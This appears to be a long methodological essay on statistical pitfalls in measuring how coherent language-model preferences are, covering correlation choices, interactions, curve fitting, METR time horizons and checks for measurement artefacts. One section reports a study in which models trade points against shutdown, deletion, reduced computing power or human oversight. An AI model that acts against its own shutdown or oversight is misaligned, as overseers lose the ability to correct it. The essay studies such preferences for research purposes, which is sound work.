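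Release date predicts the Quora cycle rate about as well as the Intelligence Index does, even though it isn't a measure of capability. Any change developers made between older and newer models, such as training the newer ones to reason before answering, could produce this pattern. Wang and colleagues say they don't claim that any of the measures causes the trends.

Switching from a linear to a logarithmic axis can change Pearson's correlation but not Spearman's, which uses only the order of the values. For the five cycle rates in the first table, Pearson's correlation with spacing is −0.92 on the linear scale and −0.99 after taking logarithms, while Spearman's is −1 both times. Wang and colleagues, discussing another of their trends, call Pearson's correlation more illuminating because it accounts for the size of the differences. That is an advantage if distances on both axes are meaningful.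 But a GPQA point may not represent the same amount of capability at 50% as at 90%, and the logarithmic scale was itself a choice.

Spearman's correlation avoids the problem by ignoring distances, so a straight decline, a decline that flattens and a near-vertical drop all score −1 if each model has fewer cycles than every less capable one. So agreement among the seven measures is good evidence about the direction of the trend but almost none about its shape. To check the shape, a researcher would have to redraw the plot with each measure in turn on the horizontal axis.

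### Does reasoning help small models more?

Some claims about coherence compare two differences. Ajayi and colleagues' results suggest, for example, that switching on reasoning improves the smallest GPT-5.4 model more than the larger ones. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning the effect of one factor (reasoning) depends on another (size). Whether an interaction exists can depend on the vertical axis.

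Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained the problem with an imaginary memory experiment. People in two conditions try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, and the share of correct answers drops more in one condition than in the other. The larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that people forget faster in that condition, because the share of correct answers is only an indicator of how much information they still have, and nobody knows the exact relationship between the two. Loftus drew four possible relationships, in all of which the share of correct answers rises with the amount of information. Two preserve the difference in forgetting, one makes it vanish, and one reverses it.

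Loftus showed that if we know only that the score rises with the underlying quantity, we can trust the direction of each factor's effect, but we can trust an interaction only if it is a *crossover*, in which a change in one factor reverses or cancels the effect of the other. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012) call the other interactions *removable*, because some rising transformation of the scale would make them disappear. Garcia Marques (2014) gives an easy rule for spotting them. In a design with two factors at two levels each, the smallest of the three effects (the two main effects and the interaction) is never interpretable.

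The next table applies this to the GPT-5.4 results for perfect ladders (all 42 head-to-head questions right) and strict monotonicity.

| Score | Version | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain in points | Share of failures that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ladders | Nano | 24% | 64% | 40 | 47% |
| Perfect ladders | Mini | 56% | 79% | 23 | 48% |
| Perfect ladders | Standard | 70% | 85% | 15 | 50% |
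| Strict monotonicity | Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 32.9 | 56% |
| Strict monotonicity | Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 20.2 | 56% |
| Strict monotonicity | Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 17.3 | 71% |

Reasoning raises Nano's share of perfect ladders by almost three times as many percentage points as the standard model's. But it removes about half of the failures at every size, so the smallest model's larger gain nearly disappears on a logarithmic axis of failures. Garcia Marques's rule leads to the same conclusion. Across Nano and the standard model, reasoning adds an average of 27.5 points and size adds an average of 33.5. The interaction, which is half the difference between the two models' gains from reasoning, is 12.5 points, the smallest of the three effects.

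Loftus also considered this kind of interaction unreliable when a score flattens towards its ceiling, because the two models' scores get closer together as they rise. Reasoning helps small models more when the gain is measured by the number of extra ladders, but not when it is measured by the proportion of failures removed. Either measure could matter to a user, but neither is evidence that reasoning does something special for small models.

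Strict monotonicity is less clear-cut. For both Nano and Mini, 56% of failures remain, so the difference between them disappears again. Between Nano and the standard model, the interaction (7.8 points) is slightly smaller than the effect of size (8.2 points). Removing it would require a scale on which the gap from 58.2% to 58.6% is as large as the gap from 25.3% to 41.3%. Such scales exist, but it is hard to think of a reason to use one. The larger gain for Nano is therefore fairly robust to a change of axis, though flat curves that pass the test could still affect it.

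One interaction in the same study remains under any increasing transformation of the score. Reasoning raised strict monotonicity for all three versions of GPT-5.4 and lowered it by 9 points for GLM-4.5 Hybrid. An increasing transformation can't turn a fall into a rise, so unless the fall is sampling noise, reasoning affected these models' strict monotonicity in opposite directions. But a crossover like this can disappear when a different score is used. Hägele and colleagues' incoherence ratio fell with model size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest. The variance alone, which isn't a transformation of the ratio, fell in both groups, so using it instead removes the crossover.

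Calling a rise sudden means that one step in capability added more coherence than earlier steps of the same size, and this comparison depends on the vertical axis. If four models at equal steps in capability score 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, their scores seem to stay at the floor and then jump on a linear axis, but climb in a straight line on a logarithmic one. However, if several models have exactly the same coherence and more capable models score higher, the trend is flat and then rises under any rescaling of the score. Showing this pattern requires enough answers per model to distinguish equal scores from scores that are small but different.

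## Fitting lines, sigmoids and power laws to few models

Researchers often fit a curve to the models' scores, then use it to say where a property began to rise quickly or where it will level out. Studies of coherence usually include about twenty models. Several very different curves can pass close to twenty points, and their predictions tend to differ most for untested models.

### Four curves and what they assume

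Let $x$ be the capability measure and $y$ the score.

- A *straight line*, $y=a+bx$, has two parameters. It keeps rising at the same rate forever, so it eventually passes 100%.
- A *sigmoid with a free ceiling*, $y=A/(1+e^{-k(x-m)})$, has three: the ceiling $A$, the steepness $k$ and the midpoint $m$. It starts near zero, climbs, and levels off at $A$.
- A *power law*, $y=aC^b$, has two, or three with a constant added as a limit. Here $C$ is a quantity such as training compute, and every tenfold increase in $C$ multiplies the score by the same factor. If $x$ is the base-10 logarithm of $C$, the curve is an exponential in $x$.
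- A *piecewise fit with a breakpoint* uses one straight line up to $x=t$ and another after it. If the lines meet, it has four parameters: a starting height, two slopes and $t$. It assumes that the second line continues without another break.

With twenty models, a straight line has ten models per parameter and a piecewise fit has five. Counting models per parameter makes a sigmoid look more reliable than it is, because only models near the ceiling help much in estimating the ceiling's height. For the piecewise fit, the fitting program tries many breakpoint positions and keeps the best, so the fit can never be worse than a straight line on the same data. A significance test that treats the breakpoint's position as known in advance will therefore find breaks too often.

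Some kind of S-shape is reasonable to expect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with capability, unless the benchmark is much too easy or much too hard for the model. Smoothing the corners where this line meets the floor and ceiling gives a sigmoid. This argument assumes a ceiling of 100%, but a coherence score may have a lower one, as utility-fit accuracy does when some pairs are ties.

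### Two ceilings for the same four scores

Suppose four models at $x=0$, 1, 2 and 3 have coherence scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.27. The table shows five curves fitted to these scores.

| Curve | Fitted parameters | Largest miss | Prediction at $x=6$ | Apparent turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 0.036 | 0.48 | none |
| Sigmoid, ceiling set to 1 | 2 | 0.003 | 0.87 | 4.05 |
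| Sigmoid, ceiling set to 0.5 | 2 | 0.012 | 0.48 | 2.94 |
| Power law | 2 | 0.008 | 3.76 | none |
| Two lines with a breakpoint | 4 | 0 | 0.72 | 1.67 |

Both sigmoids match every score to within about 0.012, but one predicts 0.87 at $x=6$ and the other 0.48. We couldn't choose between them with ordinary measurement noise. If the score of 0.27 is a share of 1,000 independent items, its standard error is 0.014, which is larger than the gap between the curves at any of the four models (at most 0.01).

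When the program chooses the ceiling, the best sigmoid misses each score by less than 0.001. But its ceiling is about 1.4 and it predicts 1.1 at $x=6$, and a share cannot exceed 1. The power law also fits well but predicts a score of 376%. The straight line has the worst fit of the five, but it predicts almost the same value as the second sigmoid, so it would be one of the best forecasts if coherence did level off at one half.

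One more model would help a lot. At $x=4$, the sigmoids predict 0.49 and 0.38, a gap that 1,000 items could easily detect.

### A midpoint is not a threshold

A sigmoid's midpoint is where the curve reaches half its ceiling, and it does not mark a capability level at which coherence emerges. In the sigmoid with a ceiling of 1, each step in $x$ multiplies the odds (the score divided by one minus the score) by 2.6 everywhere on the curve, including at the midpoint.

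The midpoint also changes with the ceiling. In the example, one ceiling puts it at 4.05, beyond all four models, and the other puts it at 2.94, almost exactly at the last one. The piecewise fit has its break at 1.67. Someone could report any of these three values as a "threshold of emergence" from the same data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits sigmoids to training runs and similarly warns that its midpoint marks the halfway level, "not a measured onset of saturation".

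The width of the rise is a better measure of suddenness. A sigmoid takes $4.4/k$ units of $x$ to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. For the first sigmoid that is 4.6 units, which is more than the range of $x$ the four models cover, so the fit describes a gradual rise.

A dispute about AI progress shows how unstable midpoints can be on real data. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time, and argues that horizons grow exponentially. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid with a free ceiling to 15 leading models and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025, already in the past. Their sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they chose the sigmoid's parameters to minimise this error,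 whereas METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, and the sigmoid has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two aren't directly comparable.

They then fitted a second model to the same data, with one sigmoid for basic ability and another for reasoning. The sigmoids' midpoints are in November 2024 and June 2026. So whether the last turning point has passed depends on the choice between two reasonable models in the same paper.

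Later data count against the single sigmoid. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. That would fit under the ceiling only if the best models of June 2025 had managed about six hours, and they fell far short of that. The 12-hour estimate is uncertain, and some of METR's alternative analyses give five to nine hours. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that the exponential forecast was fragile, and their two sets of midpoints support that. They weren't offering a rigorous forecast of their own.

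### How a curve inside each model can tilt the trend

METR estimates each model's time horizon by fitting a falling logistic curve to its success rate against task length and finding the length at which the curve crosses one half. The trend is a second fit to these time horizons, so errors in the first fit carry over to it.

Until March 2026, a penalty in METR's fitting procedure made the logistic curves slightly too shallow. This tended to lower the estimated horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made progress look a little faster than it was. Correcting the error lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

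Fitting a logistic curve can also lower a model's measured horizon when the model does better. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very short tasks. A steep curve assigns such failures almost no probability, so the best fit is a shallower curve that crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed all of the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, nearly doubled to over two hours. Across a dozen or so reasonable curves, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varies by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

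Researchers use the same kind of crossing point in preference studies.

### Switching points and the count of coherent models

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested eight models on a game in which they pick 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also brings something the model might want to avoid: less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In the sixth, picking 2 also brings free time. The intensity of these added consequences runs from 0 (none) to 10, and each model answered 50 times at each level.

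Eight models and six versions make 48 combinations. For each one, the researchers fitted

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{picks 3})}{1-P(\text{picks 3})}=\beta_0+\beta_1\times\text{intensity},$$

and calculated a *switching point*, $-\beta_0/\beta_1$, where the model should pick 3 half the time.

The slope $\beta_1$ was significant in 23 combinations. Mikaelson and colleagues write that 15 of these had switching points between 0 and 10, although their table of results contains 16. Their reported range of switching points extends to 68.83, a value from GPT-3.5 Turbo's response to oversight, where the slope is 0.03 and far from significant ($p=0.45$). The fit implies that the model picked 3 about one time in eight whatever the intensity. Calculating the switching point involves dividing by the slope, so a slope close to zero produces a huge number, and a slightly different slope could have made it 200 or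 −200. Among significant fits, the switching points run from −5.56 to 16.42, so some of these are extrapolations too.

Mikaelson and colleagues require more than a significant slope to call a combination coherent. They also use *Cohen's d*, which is the difference between the average choice at intensities 0 to 5 and the average at 6 to 10, divided by the spread within each group. Finally, they classify the shape of the change. If the share of the model's main choice never reverses direction, the change is "gradual" when it is smooth and a "binary switch" when it includes a jump of more than 30 points.

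| Criterion | Combinations out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Significant slope | 23 |
| Significant slope and switching point between 0 and 10 | 15 (16 in their table) |
| At least a "weak" trade-off: significant, $d>0.2$ | 22 |
| "Threshold-based" or better: significant, $d>0.5$, gradual or binary | 5 |
| "Adaptive": significant, $d>0.8$, gradual | 1 |

(The third row should contain 23 by the written definition. GPT-5's response to reduced computing power meets it, but the researchers moved it to "no trade-off", apparently because its choices varied by only 6 points.)

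The paper's main finding is that only 5 of the 48 combinations, about 10%, show meaningful coherence. The 17 "weak" combinations all have a significant slope and a $d$ above 0.5, but they miss the higher tiers because the researchers classed their shape as "unstable". Without the requirement about shape, 22 combinations would count as coherent.

The shape requirement resembles strict monotonicity, in that all ten steps have to go in the right direction. Sampling noise alone can make a chooser with smoothly changing preferences fail it. For example, GPT-4o's fitted curve for oversight falls smoothly from picking 3 about 98% of the time to 18%. A simulated chooser that followed this curve exactly, with 50 independent answers per level, would avoid any reversal at most about a quarter of the time, and would otherwise be classed as "unstable".

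Cohen's $d$ depends on where a model switches. In the deletion game, Claude Opus 4.1 picks 3 only when there is no risk, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picks it until the risk reaches 5 out of 10. Both switch completely between two neighbouring levels, but their $d$ values are 0.58 and 2.89 because the boundary between low and high intensity falls between 5 and 6. Opus 4.1 barely passes the 0.5 cut-off. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

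The share of combinations with a significant slope also depends on the denominator. Of the 48 combinations, 17 have no reported fit, mostly because the model made the same choice at every intensity. These count as "no trade-off". But the prompt includes an instruction to maximise points, so a model that always takes three points is consistent both with the prompt and with itself. It may have a coherent preference that none of the penalties was strong enough to outweigh. Counting only the 31 combinations with a fit raises the share with a significant slope from 48% to 74%.

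Mikaelson and colleagues don't plot these results against capability. On such a plot, Google's Gemini would look like a case of sudden emergence between two versions, because Gemini 1.5 Pro has a significant slope in none of the six games and Gemini 2.5 Pro has one in all six. Under the stricter criterion, the count rises from zero to two. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5, the counts are 0, 6 and 4 by significance, and 0, 1 and 0 by the stricter criterion.

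### Discount curves and the models left out

Mazeika and colleagues use three successive fits, each building on the last, to study how models value delayed rewards. They offered each model a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, a logistic curve gives the *indifference point*, the later amount that the model values as much as $1,000 now. Dividing $1,000 by this amount gives the value today of a dollar received after that delay.

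They then fitted two *discount curves* to these values. In their standard one-parameter forms, these are

$$D_{\text{exp}}(n)=e^{-rn}, \qquad D_{\text{hyp}}(n)=\frac{1}{1+kn},$$

where $n$ is the delay in months, and $r$ and $k$ measure impatience. An exponential discounter loses the same percentage of value every month. A hyperbolic one, like most people in experiments, loses a lot at first and less later. If a dollar loses half its value in a year under both curves, after five years it is worth 3 cents to the exponential discounter and 17 cents to the hyperbolic one.

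The third step compares the average errors of the two curves across models. As MMLU accuracy rises, the hyperbolic curve fits better and the exponential curve fits worse. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic discounting emerges in larger models. Their main analysis excludes any model whose answers "fail to produce consistent discount curves".

Leaving out models that fail the consistency check makes sense if the question is which curve best describes models that discount consistently, since comparing two curves on random answers would be uninformative. But the trend then covers only consistent models, so it can't show whether consistent discounting becomes more common with capability. Plotting the share of models that pass the check against capability would show that directly.

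The exclusion could also change the direction of the exponential trend. Suppose five models, from weakest to strongest, have these errors.

| Model | Hyperbolic error | Exponential error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Suppose we fit exponential and hyperbolic curves to the answers of five models, ordered from least to most capable. The first two give noisy answers that neither curve fits, and the other three follow an increasingly clean hyperbolic curve. Across all five, both fitting errors tend to fall with capability. If we drop the first two as inconsistent, the exponential error rises with capability. The finding that larger models become *less* exponential could therefore depend on which models are left in the plot, while the hyperbolic fit would improve either way. The models actually excluded may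 not have been the weakest.

The range of offers may also favour hyperbolic discounters. If money loses half its value in less than about a year for an exponential discounter, it would want more than 30 times as much after 60 months, and the study never offers that much. It would take the $1,000 every time at that delay, so its indifference point would be an extrapolation, like Mikaelson and colleagues' switching points above 10. A hyperbolic discounter stays within the range unless money loses half its value within about two months. If the study counted a missing indifference point as inconsistency, it would have removed impatient exponential discounters more often than equally impatient hyperbolic ones.

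To estimate exchange rates between goods, Mazeika and colleagues fit utility as a linear function of the logarithm of quantity, and drop any good whose fit has a mean squared error above 0.05. This stated cut-off is clearer, but the published exchange rates describe only the goods that the formula fits well.

### How well do fitted curves predict?

A curve's good fit to existing data is weak evidence that it will predict new data. The forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to the growth of ability in METR's data: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four had a Brier score of 0.067. Their forecasts differed widely, and the curve that levels off almost never reached tasks that take a person a month. A METR researcher objected that data going back to 2019 would rule out some of the shapes. The author added the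 older models, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

Training experiments offer a different kind of test, because researchers control the data and can train models of many sizes. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They checked whether task performance $y$ follows a simple function of the loss $x$ on held-out text,

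$$y=a\,e^{cx}+b.$$

Performance followed a well-behaved curve on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the others, it got worse with scale, changed direction, was too noisy, showed no trend, or followed a sigmoid, which the researchers call "breakthrough" scaling and consider hard to extrapolate. The 39% doesn't measure how far off the forecasts would have been, and it comes from a single collection of tasks and models.

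Lourie and colleagues' comparison of two studies is more worrying for anyone fitting a curve to twenty models. On the CommonsenseQA question set, performance changed direction with scale in one study and improved cleanly in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. One study showed no trend on another set, BoolQ, which they attribute to a range of models too narrow to reveal one. A coherence study limited to recent, strong models could easily miss a trend for the same reason.

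More flexible curves can follow more of these shapes. In 2022, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a chain of power laws joined by smooth bends:

$$y=a+bx^{-c_0}\,g_1(x)\,g_2(x)\cdots g_n(x), \qquad g_i(x)=\bigl[1+(x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\bigr]^{-c_i f_i}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of bends. Each factor $g_i$ produces one bend, where $d_i$ is its position, $f_i$ its smoothness and $c_i$ the change in slope. The formula has three parameters plus three for each bend. Unlike simple power laws, it can flatten, rise and flatten again on ordinary axes. Of five candidates, it gave the best extrapolation on 75% of language tasks and 69% of image tasks.

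That record is impressive, but the best of five can still have a large error. Caballero and colleagues also point out that with enough segments their formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit alone proves little. Fitting a flat stretch, a rise and a plateau requires two bends and nine parameters, which leaves about two models per parameter in a typical coherence study. Their plots mostly use data from around a bend to predict what comes after it, but a researcher whose models all lie on the flat stretch has no data for estimating the next bend.

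*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a possible way around this. The researchers give small models hints of varying strength, which raises their scores above the floor. They fit one sigmoid with an adjustable floor to the scores from all hint levels, then use it to predict how larger models will do without hints. A coherence study might similarly include pairs of outcomes that differ much more in value, so that even weak models give usable answers.

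The best case for fitting comes from studies that held some data back. *EdgeBench* (2026) followed five models for 12 hours on 134 tasks. A sigmoid in the logarithm of time, fitted to the first 6.5 hours, accurately predicted the average score over the remaining hours for all five models. It also fitted better than other common S-shaped curves. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, however, a sigmoid and a straight line agreed over the range used for fitting, and which one predicted later scores better varied across training runs and benchmarks.

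*EdgeBench* succeeded under conditions that are hard to reproduce with coherence scores. Each of its curves follows one model through many measurements, the forecast extends less than twice as far as the data, and the fit error shrinks as the researchers average over more tasks. A plot of coherence scores for twenty models from different developers has one point per model, and each model has its own training data. The differences in training data matter because, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a summary of work in this area, training loss tracks capability reliably as long as the training data stay the same.

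Some techniques that improve forecasts would also hide sudden emergence. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gets more stable sigmoid fits by leaving out roughly the first 1,500 hours of processor time in each run. This is sensible for predicting where a run will end up, but a study of emergence needs the early, flat part of the curve. Without it, a sudden jump from the lowest scores can look the same as a steady rise.

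Using fewer parameters is safer. METR compared its curves by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The logistic curve with a single steepness shared by all models predicted best. Estimating a separate steepness for each model seems to have added more noise than information, even with around 230 tasks. Someone fitting twenty coherence scores could start with a straight line on a suitable axis, and add a ceiling or a breakpoint only if it improves predictions for models left out of the fit.

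## Checks that tell a measurement artefact from a real change

If a plot shows coherence staying low for weaker models and then rising sharply for stronger ones, six checks can help explain the jump. They are ordered roughly from least to most effort, and the first two need no new answers from the models.

| Check | Points to an artefact | Points to a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rescore the same choices with a thresholded and a graded score | Only the thresholded score jumps | Both scores jump at the same models |
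| 2. Simulate choosers whose decisiveness grows evenly | They show the same jump | Their trend is smooth, or jumps elsewhere |
| 3. Collect more answers from models at the floor | Their scores turn out to rise slowly | Their scores stay equal within narrow margins |
| 4. Allow for related models | The jump depends on one family | The jump remains whichever family the researcher drops |
| 5. Compare a smooth curve with a breakpoint | The breakpoint predicts held-out models no better | It predicts them better, even after a correction for the search |
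| 6. Follow one model through training, with several seeds | Coherence rises gradually, or jumps only in some runs | It jumps at a similar point in most runs |

A jump can pass the first check and fail the second, because a graded score can also be a steep function of something smoother.

### Rescoring the same choices

The first check is to recompute coherence with a different metric, which needs only the raw answers. *How AI Systems Think About Education*, for example, measures coherence by utility-fit accuracy, but the researchers could also compute log-loss from the same answers.

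Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran this check on a related question in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained models on survey answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in varying proportions. The models sided with the larger group more often than its share of the training answers would predict. Counting only each model's most probable answer could alone produce this exaggeration, since a model that gave the larger group's answer a probability of 0.7 on every question would be counted as siding with that group every time. But the exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, so counting only the most probable answer can't be the whole explanation.

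Another check is to score the two orders of the options separately. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, a version of the 120-billion-parameter model Nemotron Super scores 98 out of 100 on raw decisiveness, which apparently measures how one-sided its answers are before averaging over the two orders. Its order consistency is only 70%. If its answers are nearly certain but swapping the options reverses 30% of them, averaging turns those pairs into ties and lowers decisiveness to about 69. The score from the utility fit is 62. Most of the gap between 98 and 62 could therefore be position bias, and a model that lost this bias would seem to become much more coherent.

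For some purposes the thresholded score is the right one. Suppose an assistant makes 200 sets of related choices a week, and four successive versions contradict themselves in 2%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.25% of them. The decline is steady on a logarithmic axis. But a user who can tolerate at most one contradiction a week would find the first two versions unusable and the last two fine, and a graded score alone would not show this difference.

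### Passing simulated choosers through the same pipeline

A simulation shows what the scoring does to choosers whose only difference is how reliably they follow a ranking. Take the choosers from the discussion of utility fit, whose outcomes have means with standard deviation $s$ and values that wobble with standard deviation $\sigma$. Their decisiveness $D$, and their cycle rate with one answer per pair, are

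$$D=\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{s}{\sigma}, \qquad P(\text{cycle})=\frac14-\frac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\sin^2(\pi D)}{2}\right).$$

The table shows five choosers whose decisiveness grows in equal steps. The accuracy column assumes that the researcher knows the true means.

| Decisiveness | Utility-fit accuracy, majority of 20 answers | Cycle rate | Ten answers on unrelated pairs all follow the ranking |
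|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 23% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 9% | 11% |
| 0.4 | 97% | 2.6% | 35% |

Accuracy rises sharply in the first step and then levels off. The all-or-nothing score in the last column rises mostly in the last step. If real models show a jump in the same place, they may differ only in decisiveness.

A stricter version gives each simulated chooser the measured decisiveness of one real model, then compares the chooser's other scores with the model's. GPT-4o's average confidence of 90.3% corresponds to a decisiveness of 0.40, for which the formula predicts a cycle rate of 2.4%, close to the published rate of about 2.5%. The agreement may be luck, because for a random chooser the formula gives a rate of a quarter, while the published rate is about a third.

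The result also depends on the noise that the simulation assumes. Suppose the simulated chooser follows its ranking perfectly except when it picks at random, which it does equally often on easy and hard pairs. At a decisiveness of 0.4, its cycle rate is 9%, more than three times the rate in the table. A real model with the same decisiveness and a cycle rate of 6% would look less coherent than the chooser in the table but more coherent than this one. This kind of noise is plausible because language models often refuse to choose in ethical dilemmas and may say that they are picking at random. Chawla and colleagues include it in their statistical model for this reason in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. A researcher should therefore simulate several kinds of noise and trust only conclusions that hold under all of them.

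Simulated data can also test the analysis. Chawla and colleagues generated choices from known numbers of rankings and checked whether their method could recover them. The method did well with up to four rankings but worse with five. Their least trustworthy estimates for real models are therefore the two highest, which are 4.89 rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B on moral dilemmas and 4.86 for OLMo 3 7B on city populations.

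### More samples at the floor

Hu, Liu and colleagues introduced PassUntil, a method for measuring very low success rates, in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023). The model attempts a question until it has succeeded $r$ times. If that takes $K$ attempts, the score is $r/K$. Harder questions get more attempts, so in principle the method can measure any success rate above zero. In practice, they set $r$ to 1 or 2 and stopped at a large number of attempts, such as 100,000.

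"Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation" tested models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found success rates of around one in 100,000 that rose steadily with size, where an ordinary test would have recorded only zeros. The paper used the smaller models to predict the largest model's score on a programming test to within 0.05%. On some tasks, however, performance sped up more than the paper's scaling formula allows, which it calls "accelerated emergence". Finer measurement removed the flat stretch on those tasks but not the acceleration.

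If $K$ is the number of attempts needed to get $r$ successes, the score $r/K$ overestimates the success rate, especially when $r$ is small. With $r=1$ and a true success rate of 0.001, the score averages about 0.007, because an occasional early success raises the average a lot. At a true rate of 0.5, it averages 0.69. The overestimate is proportionally largest for the weakest models, which makes a rise look gentler than it is. For $r$ of at least 2, $(r-1)/(K-1)$ avoids this bias, provided the researcher keeps sampling until the $r$-th success.

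PassUntil also requires that guessing never succeeds, so it doesn't work for forced choices between two options, where a random guess is right half the time. For these, a researcher needs either many sampled answers or a direct reading of the model's probabilities. Distinguishing a win probability of 0.51 from 0.50 by two standard errors takes about 10,000 answers.

Cycles suit the method better, since a perfectly consistent chooser produces none. Drawing fresh triples until a model has produced 20 cycles would estimate its cycle rate with a standard error of roughly 22% of that rate. At a true rate of 0.00065, this would take about 31,000 triples, compared with the 2,400 in the Quora experiment of Wang and colleagues.

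### How many independent models there are

Ajayi and colleagues tested 16 configurations, nine without reasoning and seven with it. Six models appear in both groups, so they tested only ten different models. Three of these are sizes of GPT-5.4 and two are versions of GLM-4.5, so the ten models come from at most seven families.

Configurations from one family tend to have similar scores, so each additional one contributes less information. A standard approximation for the number of independent cases is

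$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of configurations, $\rho$ is the correlation between scores within a family, and $m$ is the average family size, counted once per configuration. GPT-5.4 accounts for six configurations, GLM-4.5 for three and Opus 4.6 for two. If the remaining models all come from different families, $m$ is 3.5. With $\rho=0.8$, the 16 configurations are worth about five independent ones.

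This formula is for an average score. For a trend, related models can be very useful, because a comparison within one family holds much of the training recipe fixed. The researcher can give every family $f$ its own starting level $a_f$ and fit one shared slope $b$,

$$y_{if}=a_f+b\,x_{if}+\text{noise},$$

where $x_{if}$ and $y_{if}$ are the capability and coherence of model $i$ in that family. Suppose one developer's models have capabilities of 20 and 30 and both score 0.6, while another's have capabilities of 50 and 60 and both score 0.8. A plot of all four shows a jump between 30 and 50. The shared slope is zero, so the jump is a difference between developers.

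In an informal 2026 research note, *your model organisms might be fried*, a team at Arcadia Alignment found some evidence that more capable models in the same family have more decisive preferences. Decisiveness also rose with capability across families, but not consistently among the strongest models.

A *leave-one-family-out* analysis refits the trend once for each family, leaving out that family's models, and reports the weakest result. Wang and colleagues' 20 models come from ten developers, with four each from Anthropic and OpenAI and three from Google. They ran this analysis on tedium aversion, the tendency to avoid the longer version of a task more when the task is dull. The correlation with capability was weakest, at 0.49, without Google's Gemini models. The same analysis would be just as easy for cycles, and more informative than trying further capability measures.

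Dropping a family doesn't remove its influence on the others, though. Liu and colleagues used versions of Llama with different political leanings to train smaller models, a form of distillation. The training material contained no explicit opinion questions, but the leanings carried over, even to models from other families. Developers also train models on other models' answers on a large scale. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 training pairs for OLMo 3, in which Qwen3 32B wrote the better answers and Qwen3 0.6B the worse ones. OLMo and Qwen would count as separate families in any of these analyses. The consistency of choices might not carry over in the same way as the opinions Liu and colleagues measured, but it would be risky to assume that it doesn't.

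### Testing a breakpoint

Piecewise fits search for the best breakpoint, which produces too many false breaks. If a fit tried 15 positions, with an independent test at the 5% level for each, it would find a "significant" break in 54% of data sets that have none. Tests at neighbouring positions overlap, so the true rate is lower, but still well above 5%.

Simulation can correct for the search:

1. Fit the smooth curve and measure how far the models scatter around it.
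2. Generate 1,000 artificial data sets from that curve, with the same capabilities, the same scatter and the same resemblance within families.
3. Search each one for its best break and record how much the break reduces the error.
4. Accept the real break only if it reduces the error by more than 95% of the artificial ones do.

In the second part of the test, the researcher fits both curves without one family, predicts that family's scores, and repeats this for every family. The researcher leaves out whole families because a curve can predict GPT-5.4 Mini fairly well just by passing near the other two GPT-5.4 sizes. If the break moves a long way when one family is left out, that family probably created it.

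A study of twenty models can detect only a large jump. If the models are evenly spread and the jump is in the middle, a straight line captures about three quarters of the variation that the jump causes. To stand out from the line by two standard errors, the jump has to be almost twice as large as the typical scatter of the models, and correcting for the search for the break's location means it has to be larger still. So failing to find a break in a study of this size is weak evidence that coherence rises smoothly.

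### Following one model through training

Models from different developers differ in data, size and training method all at once. *Checkpoints*, which are copies of one model saved during training, avoid much of this. The most relevant study of preferences across checkpoints is *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, which uses OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters. Its developers released copies from several stages:

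- *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers
- *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers
- *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which it earns rewards for good answers.

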